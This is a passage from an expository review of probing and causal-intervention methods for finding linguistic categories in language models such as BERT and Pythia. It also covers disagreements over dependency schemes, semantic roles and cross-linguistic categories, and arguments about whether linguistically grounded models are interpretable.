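| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

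BERT's states have only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions ruins word prediction whatever those directions represent. The evidence of use is clearer for coarse part of speech, because removing it lowers word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions does. Phrase boundaries are readable but unused. A probe finds them with 83% to 85% accuracy, where guessing would give about 59%, yet removing them does not make word prediction worse.

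The results changed somewhat when Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted. Removing coarse part-of-speech information then lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, mostly on function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, and in some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Removing phrase ends now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and removing them at layer 6 lowered it most. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but no longer use them by the last one.

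### Removing the wrong thing

How well projection works depends on the probe that supplies the direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe can use correlated features even when the category's own features would give it perfect accuracy.

For example, suppose the first coordinate carries the category and the second carries something else the model needs, and the closest examples of the two classes are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates them, with each point 1 unit from the boundary. A probe along (1, 1) puts each point about 1.41 units away. Training that maximises this distance therefore produces the probe along (1, 1), even though the first coordinate alone is enough to separate the classes.

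Removing the direction (1, 1) subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each, which turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5) and (5, 1) into (2, −2). The second coordinate was positive in both states, but it is now negative in the second state because its new value also depends on the first coordinate. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second coordinate ignored the category before the removal but now depends on it.

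Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained classifiers. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and they used INLP to remove information about whether negation words such as "never" were present. They had trained the classifier on examples that either all contained such words or all lacked them, so it could not have learned to rely on negation, and removing negation should not have harmed it. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation. The random-direction control might not reveal this mistake, because removing random directions is unlikely to remove the correlated feature.

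One reply is to use methods that remove less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reruns the BERT experiments with two of them. For each label, mean projection finds the difference between the average state for that label and the average of all the other states, and removes only that direction. LEACE makes the smallest change that leaves a linear probe with no useful information about the label. *LEACE* (2023) also gives a version for when each word's label is known. This version subtracts the part of the state that the label predicts. For example, if plural states average (2, 5) and singular states average (−2, 5), and the two are equally common, a plural state at (3, 4) moves to (1, 4) and a singular state at (−3, 4) moves to (−1, 4). Both groups then average (0, 5).

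Mean projection lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% for coarse parts of speech and to 79.5% for dependency labels. LEACE lowered it to 90.2% and 86.8%, respectively. Removing equal numbers of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so the effects are real, but they are far smaller than those found with INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran INLP, random directions did more damage than the category's own directions in two of three cases.

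Even gentler removal can erase categories correlated with the target. In the toy model, role and animacy share the x axis, so giving agents and patients the same average also erases animacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which removes a category while preserving the states' covariance with a second label. This protects a correlated feature only if the researcher knows to specify it, and it can't separate two categories that always occur together.

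Another reply is to switch the category instead of removing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared these approaches on sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They tried to change the number of "boy" without changing the number of "keys", and used separate probes to check both. Completeness measures how fully the target changed, and selectivity measures how little the other category did. (Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" for something else.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

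$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

At BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the state across their boundaries to the opposite value. It scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same measures. At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, so the last layer uses grammatical number.

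Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because every English noun is singular or plural. BERT never produces a state without number, and neither BERT nor the checking probe has learned to handle one. The probe's scores for removal are therefore less trustworthy than its scores for switching. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to Pythia-70M, a very small model, and reports perfect completeness for a new method called HDMI.

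### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested which encodings of grammatical number BERT uses. They chose a task that a model can't solve without number, such as filling the gap in "the boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" with "goes" or "go". If removing an encoding harms performance, BERT was using that encoding.

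Number is readable almost everywhere. Linear probes removed nearly all uncertainty about it at both nouns and verbs in every layer, and one probe trained on nouns and verbs together did about as well. From this, a designer might conclude that BERT has one "plural" direction for all words. The interventions showed otherwise, because BERT relies on separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. (A subspace is a set of directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin.)

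Lasri and colleagues also traced how number gets from the subject to the verb. The transfer happens between layers 3 and 8, and most of the information passes through other words. The noun's number is still readable in layers 9 to 12, although BERT has probably already used it for agreement by then. An intervention at the noun in layer 11 could therefore have no effect on agreement, even though BERT uses the noun's number to choose the verb.

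These experiments used INLP, so the objection about correlated features applies here too, but the damage should be more limited. Number has two values, so each round removes only one direction, whereas a round for dependency labels removes up to 41.

### Swapping one direction between two sentences

A minimal pair offers a more natural way to switch a category, since the second sentence supplies a real value for it. The model runs on both sentences, and the researcher copies only the part of the state that lies along a chosen direction. If a is a direction of length 1, the new state for the base sentence is

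$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big(h_{\text{source}}\cdot a-h_{\text{base}}\cdot a\big)\,a$$

With a base state of (3, 4), a source state of (−2, 1) and a = (1, 0), the new state is (−2, 4). The first coordinate comes from the source and the second from the base.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction *a*. It starts from a random direction and adjusts it until the swap makes the model predict the source sentence's next word. DAS keeps the model's parameters fixed, whereas Geiger and colleagues' interchange intervention training fixes the location and changes the parameters.

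*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing DAS with other ways of choosing the direction *a*. It has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym. Each task uses pairs of grammatical sentence beginnings that require different continuations. For example, "the author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "the authors near the senators" with "are". For each task, a method learns its direction from 400 examples and is tested on a separate 100.

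The score is the log odds-ratio, which measures how far the swap shifts the model's prediction from the base's next word to the source's. If the model gives "is" and "are" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before the swap and 0.2 and 0.8 after it, the score is ln(4 × 4) = 2.77. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best word position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers.

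They tested seven methods on Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. The methods were DAS, a linear probe's direction, the difference between the two classes' average states, linear discriminant analysis, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and a random vector.

DAS can find a direction that has an effect even where the model has no relevant category. To correct for this, Arora and colleagues retrained every method with arbitrary next words, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". They then subtracted the resulting effects from the original ones.

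| Pythia size | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted | Difference in means, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has by far the largest raw effect at every size, but the adjustment removes most of its lead, and the ordinary probe then does better in the larger models. An adjusted score can exceed the raw one if a swap moves the arbitrary words the wrong way. Random vectors scored at most 0.05 before adjustment, so the probe directions in these models affect the output as well as describing the states. In the largest model, a raw score of 3.42 means that the swap multiplies the odds of the source's word by about 31.

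The toy model shows how a learned direction can create an effect even though the model ignores role. "Animals" is at (1, 1) and "seeds" is at (−1, 1). Both are plural, so swapping role along the x axis leaves the probability of "need" at 0.98. If a search instead chooses the diagonal direction, a = (1, 1)/√2, the swap moves "animals" to (0, 0), where the probability is 0.50. The diagonal turns a difference in role into a change in number. A search that rewards changes in the output will favour such directions.

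CausalGym also shows that the position in a sentence where a model uses a category can change from layer to layer. In "no athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "no" allows the sentence to continue with "any". In the fully trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the information moves from "no" to "that" in the early layers, then to "has", and then to "landed". During training, the direct route from "no" to the end of the sentence appeared first, and the intermediate steps came later.

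### Readable before causal

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (September 2026) makes a much stronger claim about the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The paper covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. For each, Xun trained a probe to read a target variable, added the probe's direction to the hidden state, and measured whether the correct answer's score rose.

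By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes were almost perfect at every model size, with an AUC of at least 0.990. But adding the direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It lowered the answer's score in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and raised it in one. About two of 48 results would pass the threshold of two standard deviations by chance, so these five exceptions don't support much of a conclusion.

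Xun also reports that the states came to vary far more along the probe direction during training, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, while the effect of the added vector stayed tiny. Xun interprets this to mean that models represent the variable more strongly as they train but use it less.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, especially since CausalGym found sizeable effects for probe directions in the same family of models. Arora and colleagues copied a real value from another sentence and counted the best position at each layer, whereas Xun added a fixed vector at the one site selected for the probe. Changing a variable may not work well at a site chosen for reading it. Xun found no effect at any strength tested, so a weak intervention is not an obvious explanation, but a poor choice of site remains possible.

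Xun's tasks also differ in that they contrast answer formats, with variations such as distracting cues, and none tests a linguistic category. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2, another family of open models, found an effect in the same direction, but Xun rates that evidence as "weak" under the paper's own rules. The paper comes from a single author at a company and is best treated as a warning that an accurate probe may not provide a useful control. It doesn't establish that grammar becomes readable before models use it.

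### Tracing a category through learning

In *Perturbation* (March 2026), Rozner and Shain train a model on one deliberately wrong example and check which other sentences its predictions change for, without looking for a direction. For example, the model learns to put the invented word "glam" in place of "duck" in "a duck quacks". If it represents the animal sense of "duck" separately, "glam" should also become more likely in "the duck led her ducklings", and by a smaller amount where "duck" is a food or an action.

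The tests on word endings and word senses used RoBERTa, ModernBERT and GPT-BERT, which predict hidden words from the context on both sides. One test contrasts the "-er" of "taller" with the "-er" of "teacher". In the large RoBERTa, the changes sorted words into these two classes with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. An untrained copy scored 0.52, and its changes spread mainly between words that shared a token, regardless of class.

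The syntax experiment used the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and sentences with a gap, such as "I know who the man liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". The effect of wrong training on one kind of gap sentence spread to other kinds, but much less to closely matched sentences without a gap. This difference was absent in the untrained model and appeared after about 2,000 training steps.

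The method's results on untrained models are an advantage over DAS, which finds effects even in models that have learned nothing. But the method gives evidence of a different kind of use. It shows that sentences share something when the model learns, not where the model stores it or how to change it. A designer who claims that ARG0 occupies a particular block of the hidden state would still need to test that claim by intervening on the block.

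### Maps that can match anything

DAS assumes that a category lies along a straight line. A model might represent it along a curve, so researchers could allow a more flexible map between hidden states and categories. But Sutter and colleagues argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to any algorithm, which would make a successful match meaningless.

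A false theory of the toy model is enough to show the problem. Under this theory, the model computes the verb from two variables. Role, r, is 1 for agents and −1 for patients. The other variable, m, is 1 for plural agents and singular patients, and −1 for singular agents and plural patients. Under the theory, the model predicts "need" when m × r = 1. This gives the right verb for all four nouns, and it implies that changing role while holding m fixed must change the verb.

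Now use the map

$$r=x,\qquad m=xy$$

which one can reverse with x = r and y = mr. "Animals" has r = 1 and m = 1. Replacing its r with the value from "seeds" gives r = −1 and m = 1, which maps back to the state (−1, −1). The probability of "need" falls from 0.98 to 0.02, as the theory predicts, and every other swap between these nouns also comes out right. The test would confirm that the model uses role, although it doesn't. All the work happens in the map, which changes y whenever someone changes r.

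A linear map can't do this, because no linear function of x and y equals xy at all four points. Allowing only linear maps therefore rules out this false theory, but only by assuming that real categories lie along straight lines, which may not be true in some layers. In Canby and colleagues' experiments on BERT, curved interventions were more reliable in layers 1 to 9 and linear ones in layers 10 to 12. If a linear search finds nothing, the model may not use the category, or it may use it in a form that a linear map can't represent.

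Rozner and Shain describe linear DAS as both too expressive, because it finds effects in untrained models, and not expressive enough, because it can miss curved structure in trained ones. Loosening or tightening the method's restriction to reduce one problem makes the other worse.

### What a designed model would have to pass

A model with built-in categories can avoid much of this difficulty. If its designer reserves 25 numbers for ARG0 before training, researchers don't have to search for a map afterwards. They can swap those numbers between two sentences, and the result can't be attributed to a learned direction.

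Suppose the base is "the lions chased the zebras" and the source is "the tigers chased the zebras". After the swap, the model should complete "the zebras were chased by the" with "tigers". It should still treat the event as past and the zebras as the ones chased. The swap should work too when the source is a passive, such as "the zebras were chased by the tigers", where the agent comes last. If it doesn't, the block might hold the first noun instead of the agent.

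A successful swap would be more convincing if swapping the same 25 numbers in a matched model without the built-in category, or 25 other numbers in the designed model, had much less effect. The words should remain visible to the model during these tests, because a model that can attend to "lions" elsewhere might not use the ARG0 block.

Developers have run parts of this programme on some of the designs described earlier.

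| Design | Intervention and result | Test that would add most |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues' BERT | Swapping the relation between verb phrases at the verb: close to 100% of outputs correct | The same swap on sentences outside the artificial dataset |
| Geiger and colleagues' grid-world model | Swapping blocks for size, colour and shape: 75% correct on a new size combination with the combined training | Swapping blocks of the same size that have no assigned category |
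| Zhang and colleagues' role-based autoencoder | Changing coordinates until "causes" becomes "means": 71 of 100 edits succeeded | Counting only edits that leave the other roles unchanged |
| Guide Labs' Steerling-8B | Deleting the residual: small effect on several benchmarks | Swapping one named unit between two texts |
| Wang and colleagues' bracketed models | No intervention on the closing brackets | Swapping the state at "VP)" between sentences |

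Geiger and colleagues' models come closest to passing, partly because their training rewarded correct behaviour after swaps.

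## Disagreement over the categories themselves

Swapping an ARG0 block between two sentences is a fair test only if people agree on which phrases count as ARG0, and they often don't. Linguists have competing theories, and categories that suit one language may not suit another. A trained model may also divide language in a way that no linguist has proposed.

### Two heads for one phrase

In a dependency analysis, a word's head is the word it depends on. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compares two annotation schemes that often choose different heads. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words, such as nouns and main verbs, directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) places function words, such as prepositions and auxiliaries, higher in the tree. The table shows part of the sentence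 "the dog has chased the cat from the room". A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root.

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in UD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | chased | none (root) | 1 | 0 |
| chased | none (root) | has | 0 | 1 |
| from | room | chased | 2 | 2 |
| the (before "room") | room | room | 2 | 4 |
| room | chased | from | 1 | 3 |

UD and SUD both have good reasons for how they treat prepositions. In Finnish, "from the room" is the single word "huoneesta", whose ending means "from". UD links the verb to the word for "room" in both English and Finnish, so the trees stay parallel. But verbs often require particular prepositions, as "depend" requires "on", and this is easier to describe if the verb links directly to the preposition, as in SUD.

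The choice between UD and SUD also changes the model a designer builds. The attention penalty in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* can reward attention between a word and its dependents. It would strengthen attention between "chased" and "room" with UD trees, and between "chased" and "from" with SUD trees.

Kulmizev and colleagues tested which trees are easier to recover from multilingual BERT and from ELMo, using 13 languages. Their probe learns a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two transformed hidden states match the number of links between the words:

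$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d_{\text{tree}}(w_i,w_j)$$

The distance between "chased" and "room" should be 1 in UD and 2 in SUD. A second probe predicts each word's depth, which determines which of two linked words is the head. The score is the percentage of words that receive the correct head.

UD scored higher than SUD overall, by 4 points when the probe could combine all of BERT's layers. In layers 7 and 8, UD led by 10 points or more in Italian and Japanese. SUD did better in Basque, and neither was clearly ahead in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

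The probe may do worse on taller trees, which could explain UD's lead in most languages without BERT organising them in UD's way. In the example above, the longest path from the root has two links in UD and four in SUD. The averages over the 13 languages are 4.20 and 5.91. UD's lead was larger in languages where SUD added more height, with a correlation of 0.82.

Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on top of BERT. The parsers found the correct head 89.9% of the time for UD and 89.6% for SUD, a difference that could be due to chance. SUD trees are therefore not harder to learn in general. But this training also adjusted BERT itself, so the result doesn't show that BERT's original states fit both schemes equally well. The SUD trees were also converted automatically from the UD trees, so a model that encodes one analysis contains most of the information required for the other.

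### How many semantic roles there are

Semantic roles are even less settled. Levin (2019) writes in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* that a list of roles should be short enough to support general statements and long enough to cover every argument of every verb, and that linguists have struggled to find one that is both. For example, *Multi-Task Learning for Joint Semantic Role and Proto-Role Labeling* (2022) raises the question of whether a recipient, like "the birds" in "she gave the birds seeds", needs its own role or counts as a patient.

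In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed replacing the traditional roles of agent and patient with two clusters of properties, which he called proto-roles. A participant has a property if the verb's meaning guarantees it.

| Proto-Agent properties | Proto-Patient properties |
|---|---|
| takes part voluntarily | changes state |
| is sentient or perceives something | measures the event's progress, like a house being built |
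| causes an event or a change in another participant | is causally affected by another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | is stationary relative to another participant |
| exists independently of the event | does not exist independently of the event |

The participant with the most Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject, and the one with the most Proto-Patient properties becomes the object. Membership in either role is a matter of degree. The subject of "assassinate" has every Proto-Agent property, whereas the subject of "see" is sentient but need not act voluntarily or cause anything. The subject of "require" need not even be sentient, since plants require light, and perhaps its only Proto-Agent property is independent existence. A scheme that labels both the assassin and the plant ARG0 groups very different participants. The object of "frighten" has both a Proto-Agent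 property, sentience, and a Proto-Patient property, change of state.

Dowty treats traditional roles as names for common combinations of properties. An instrument causes something and moves but isn't sentient, and an experiencer is sentient but neither acts voluntarily nor causes the event. The five Proto-Agent properties alone allow 13 combinations, counting the empty one, because acting voluntarily requires sentience and all four properties other than independent existence presuppose it. The properties don't determine which combinations deserve names, so the length of a list of roles depends on how many someone chooses to name.

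Some verbs divide the properties almost evenly between their two arguments. "Animals fear thunder" and "thunder frightens animals" can describe the same situation with different subjects. A designer who reserves a block for agents has to decide whether "animals" belongs there in both sentences, and can't get the answer from Dowty's theory.

People appear to be sensitive to these properties. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), people rated subjects as more agent-like than objects, and objects as more patient-like than subjects. The agent cluster looks more stable than the patient cluster. *Computational linking theory* (2016) grouped arguments by people's judgments of their properties. As the number of groups increased, one group kept the structure Dowty gave the Proto-Agent, while the Proto-Patient looked more like a collection of several roles. This is a reason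 to expect more trouble from an ARG1 block than from an ARG0 block.

A designer could give each property its own coordinate instead of using roles. The coordinates could also hold intermediate values, which suits graded judgments. In *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023), for example, people rated on a five-point scale how likely a noun was to be an agent. But researchers disagree about the properties too. Levin describes proposals to add possession, for verbs like "give", and to combine existence with change of state. *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* (2019) describes one dataset with 18 properties and a successor with 14 refined ones.

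### Categories for one language and for comparing languages

Even a perfect analysis of English might not carry over to other languages. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, argues that every language has its own categories, because the criteria for identifying them differ between languages. He calls these descriptive categories, such as "the Russian Dative". Linguists who compare languages need separate definitions, which he calls comparative concepts.

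His comparative concept of a dative case is a marker whose functions include marking the recipient of verbs like "give", when the recipient is marked differently from the thing given. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both match this definition, but each has many properties that the definition leaves out. Despite its name, the Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, does not match, because it marks a person who is made to do something but not a recipient.

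Tenses vary in the same way. The Spanish Future can also express probability, so "vendrá" can mean "will come" or "is probably coming". The Future in Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, can express habits but not probability. Both match Haspelmath's comparative concept of a future tense, though he denies that they are the same category.

Haspelmath holds that speakers don't need comparative concepts, and that such concepts can't be right or wrong, only more or less suited to comparing languages. This creates a problem for anyone who probes many languages with one set of labels. The parts of speech in Universal Dependencies (UD) are meant to apply to every language, so they work much like comparative concepts. If Haspelmath is right, a model, like a speaker, could handle a language perfectly without a separate class for each tag. A failed probe would then be weak evidence that the model's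 grammar was poor.

Not all linguists accept the distinction. Reiner argues in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing* that comparative concepts are simply categories that exist in more than one language.

### Grammatical features that languages share inside a model

Experiments on multilingual models bear on this dispute but don't settle it. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical number, gender, tense and similar concepts in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built for those 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the model's middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer's states into features, and listed the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

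For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across all the lists. For two lists of 32, that would be about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The results for the two models were similar, so sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced training corpus.

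Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The probes evidently depend on a small set of shared features.

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the model's output by having Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the intended concept, for instance from present to past tense, and rarely changed the other concepts they checked. However, they chose the features by hand and had to tune the strength of the change for particular concepts and languages. Some attempts failed or produced nonsense, and some features with a large effect on the probes had little effect on what the model wrote.

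This is good evidence that the model reuses representations across languages, and a designer could reasonably hope that a "plural" coordinate trained in one language would help in another. It doesn't refute Haspelmath, who accepts that categories in different languages are often similar. The experiment also labeled "plural" or "past" as the same category in every language, so it could not show that they were different. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that languages use the same category in different ways. The word for "sun" is masculine in French and feminine in German, for example, so a shared gender feature can't determine an article by itself.

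A more direct test would use categories that only partly match across languages. Suppose raising a "future" feature made a model write about future events in both Spanish and Lezgian. If it did so without also adding the meaning of probability in Spanish and habit in Lezgian, the model would have something close to Haspelmath's comparative concept. If the feature added those meanings too, the model's categories would be closer to his descriptive categories.

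### Categories that overlap inside a model

Models might also combine categories that an annotation scheme keeps apart. In the Llama experiments, "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of different values. Brinkmann and colleagues think this is because many languages express number and gender in one form, such as the French pronoun "il".

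Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, looked for such overlaps among parts of speech. They averaged the hidden states of all words a probe classed as auxiliaries, subtracted this average from the hidden states of verbs, and ran the probe again. If the two categories had nothing in common, the probe should still recognise the verbs.

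In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, subtracting the auxiliary average reduced accuracy on verbs by 53%, while subtracting the verb average reduced accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%. Subtracting random vectors had little effect. Starace and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because auxiliaries modify verbs but verbs don't usually modify auxiliaries. However, subtracting the average for determiners, which modify nouns, reduced accuracy on nouns by only 2%.

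The probe could produce the same asymmetry by itself. Suppose verbs are at (2, −1) and auxiliaries at (2, 3). The probe labels a point "auxiliary" if its second coordinate is positive. Otherwise, it labels the point "verb" if the first coordinate is above 1 and "noun" if it isn't. Subtracting the auxiliary average from a verb gives (0, −4), which the probe labels a noun. Subtracting the verb average from an auxiliary gives (0, 4), which it still labels an auxiliary. Both categories have the same first coordinate, but the probe uses it only to distinguish verbs from nouns.

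Many grammars treat auxiliaries as a kind of verb, so RoBERTa is not necessarily wrong to represent the two with some overlap. UD's separate tags may just be finer than the distinction RoBERTa makes most strongly. A designer who required separate regions for the two tags would be working against what training tends to produce.

Starace and colleagues found both shared and language-specific patterns in XLM-R, a multilingual model. Subtracting the English average for a part of speech from Italian words of the same class reduced accuracy by about 70% on average. But subtracting the average for pronouns reduced accuracy in identifying subjects by 56% in English, compared with 5% in Italian and 2% in Greek. This may be partly because Italian and Greek often omit subject pronouns.

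### Meanings with no human counterpart

The September 2026 paper *Xeno-Interpretability* considers a more radical possibility, that models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It calls these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can interpret, the xeno-representations are whatever remains:

$$X=M\setminus H$$

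The paper's best argument is that researchers' search methods favor familiar categories. A probe needs labels, and steering methods usually start from a contrast that someone has already described. Even when a method finds features without labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can name the results. They would therefore probably find mostly familiar categories whether or not a model also contains unfamiliar ones.

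The paper also argues mathematically that if there are infinitely many possible hidden states, some properties of those states have no finite description. A property can be defined as any set of states, so there are uncountably many properties but only countably many finite descriptions.

This argument establishes very little about meaning. There are also uncountably many sets of room temperatures, but nobody would infer that a thermometer has concepts beyond our understanding. Real models also store numbers with finite precision, so they have a finite number of possible states. With N states there are 2^N properties, and in principle someone could describe each by listing its states, though the list might be impossibly long. The paper accepts that most of these properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people can't interpret.

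One proposal is to look for structures that researchers can find repeatedly and that change the model's behaviour when altered, but for which every attempted description is poor or unstable. It is hard to distinguish a meaning that people can't grasp from one that nobody has described yet. For example, some of the unnamed concepts in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B turned out to have ordinary descriptions when someone examined them.

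Zhang and colleagues left some inference steps unclassified, which shows that a human scheme can be incomplete. Models that induce their own trees can produce different trees from run to run, so a model need not have a single natural analysis.

### Working with unsettled categories

A designer can reply that a category doesn't have to be uniquely right to be useful. If an ARG0 block lets someone replace "animals" with "birds" without changing the rest of the sentence, it is useful whatever linguists decide about the subject of "require". This is close to Haspelmath's attitude to comparative concepts. But a designer who argues this way can no longer claim that the model has captured the true structure of language, only that it follows a particular scheme and that the scheme helps with particular tasks. Linguistic categories then have to be judged against any other labels that might work better,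 including ones with no basis in linguistics.

Another answer is to test several schemes side by side, as Kulmizev and colleagues did. A designer could train matched models on UD and SUD trees and compare their predictions, their grammar scores and the effects of swapping parts of their hidden states. If both models did equally well, the disagreement over heads would matter less in practice. However, a test can favour one scheme for reasons unrelated to how the model works, as tree height shows, so the measures have to be fair to both. The comparison can also only identify the best of the schemes tested.

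Researchers can also estimate how many labels are mistakes by having two people annotate the same sentences independently. Suppose they choose between two labels and each makes a mistake 5% of the time. They will agree in

$$0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$$

or 90.5% of cases. From that level of agreement, researchers could work back to the 5% error rate. Even a probe that always found the correct category would then score only about 95% against one person's labels, so a score of 94% would leave little to explain. The proto-role dataset with 18 properties used one annotator, which rules out this calculation, while its successor used two.

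The calculation assumes that each case has a correct answer and that the annotators make their mistakes independently. When a property is graded, two annotators may disagree because the case is borderline. Annotators may also agree because they follow the same instructions. Two annotators using the UD guidelines will both mark "room" as the head of "from the room", while two using the SUD guidelines will both mark "from". Perfect agreement within either pair would not show which word is the head.

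## The argument that linguistic grounding makes models interpretable

Even if linguists agreed on every label, people might still be unable to interpret a model built around those labels. The argument that they could has five premises:

1. The model represents the linguistic category.
2. The model's behaviour runs through that representation.
3. The people who need an explanation understand the category.
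4. The categories cover what those people want explained.
5. The cost is acceptable, and looking for structure after training would do worse.

If all five premises are true, someone can explain an output by pointing to the categories that produced it. Researchers have defended several versions of this argument, each relying more on some premises than on others.

### Rudin, Wong and Zhang

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes a general case for interpretability by design and objects to training a second, simpler model to explain one that people can't follow. A second model that matched the first completely would make the first unnecessary, and one that doesn't will give some wrong explanations. Even if the two models make the same predictions, they may reach them differently. For example, if the first model predicts rearrest from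 age and criminal history, the second could make the same predictions from race, which correlates with both. Its explanations would then describe a computation that the first model never performed. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because people can follow its computation directly.

One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. A judge could apply the rules by hand. Nobody could work through a language model by hand, even one with a block for ARG0, because billions of other parameters determine what enters the block and what happens to that information afterwards. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained models, and linguistically grounded models are close to the lightly constrained end. Rudin's claim about faithful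 explanations therefore applies only to the part of the model that the designer constrained.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) puts the explicit structure outside the network. A language model translates each sentence into a line of a probabilistic program, which describes possible states of the world and how likely they are. A separate inference engine then calculates answers from the program. For example, when the system is told who won a tug-of-war match, it adds the result as a condition and recalculates who is likely to win the next one. People can read and edit the program that the answers are calculated from, but the language model that writes it is as hard to understand as any other.

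Zhang, whose thesis Freitas supervised, argues mainly that separating the parts of a sentence's meaning gives people control, because they can edit one part at a time. Zhang also expects that aligning a model's latent variables with formal semantic features will make the model more interpretable and safer. Control requires less than Rudin's kind of interpretability, because an editor only has to know which part to change and what the change will do.

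### Representation and use

There is good evidence for the first premise, even in ordinary models. The second has less support, because a category can be readable from a model's representations even if the model doesn't use it.

In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) make the second premise part of their definition. They count a method as intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. A block labelled ARG0 that really held the first noun would also meet this definition, so linguistic grounding needs a stricter test, in which changing the block has to change the output in the way that a new agent would.

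### Whether people can use the labels

Rudin calls interpretability domain-specific, which means that a model can be interpretable to one group of people and not to another. A linguist knows what ARG0 means, but a doctor who reads a model's summary of a patient's notes probably doesn't. This may matter less than it seems, since the audience for explanations could be a small group of developers, who can learn a few technical terms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

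The number of labels may be a bigger obstacle than their names. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. "Animals require oxygen for survival" has four labelled parts, which is manageable, but a page with 30 such sentences has 120. Adding categories to explain more of the model's behaviour makes this worse. Nobody can keep track of the tens of thousands of named concepts in Steerling-8B, so people would need software to select the relevant ones and would then have to trust the selection.

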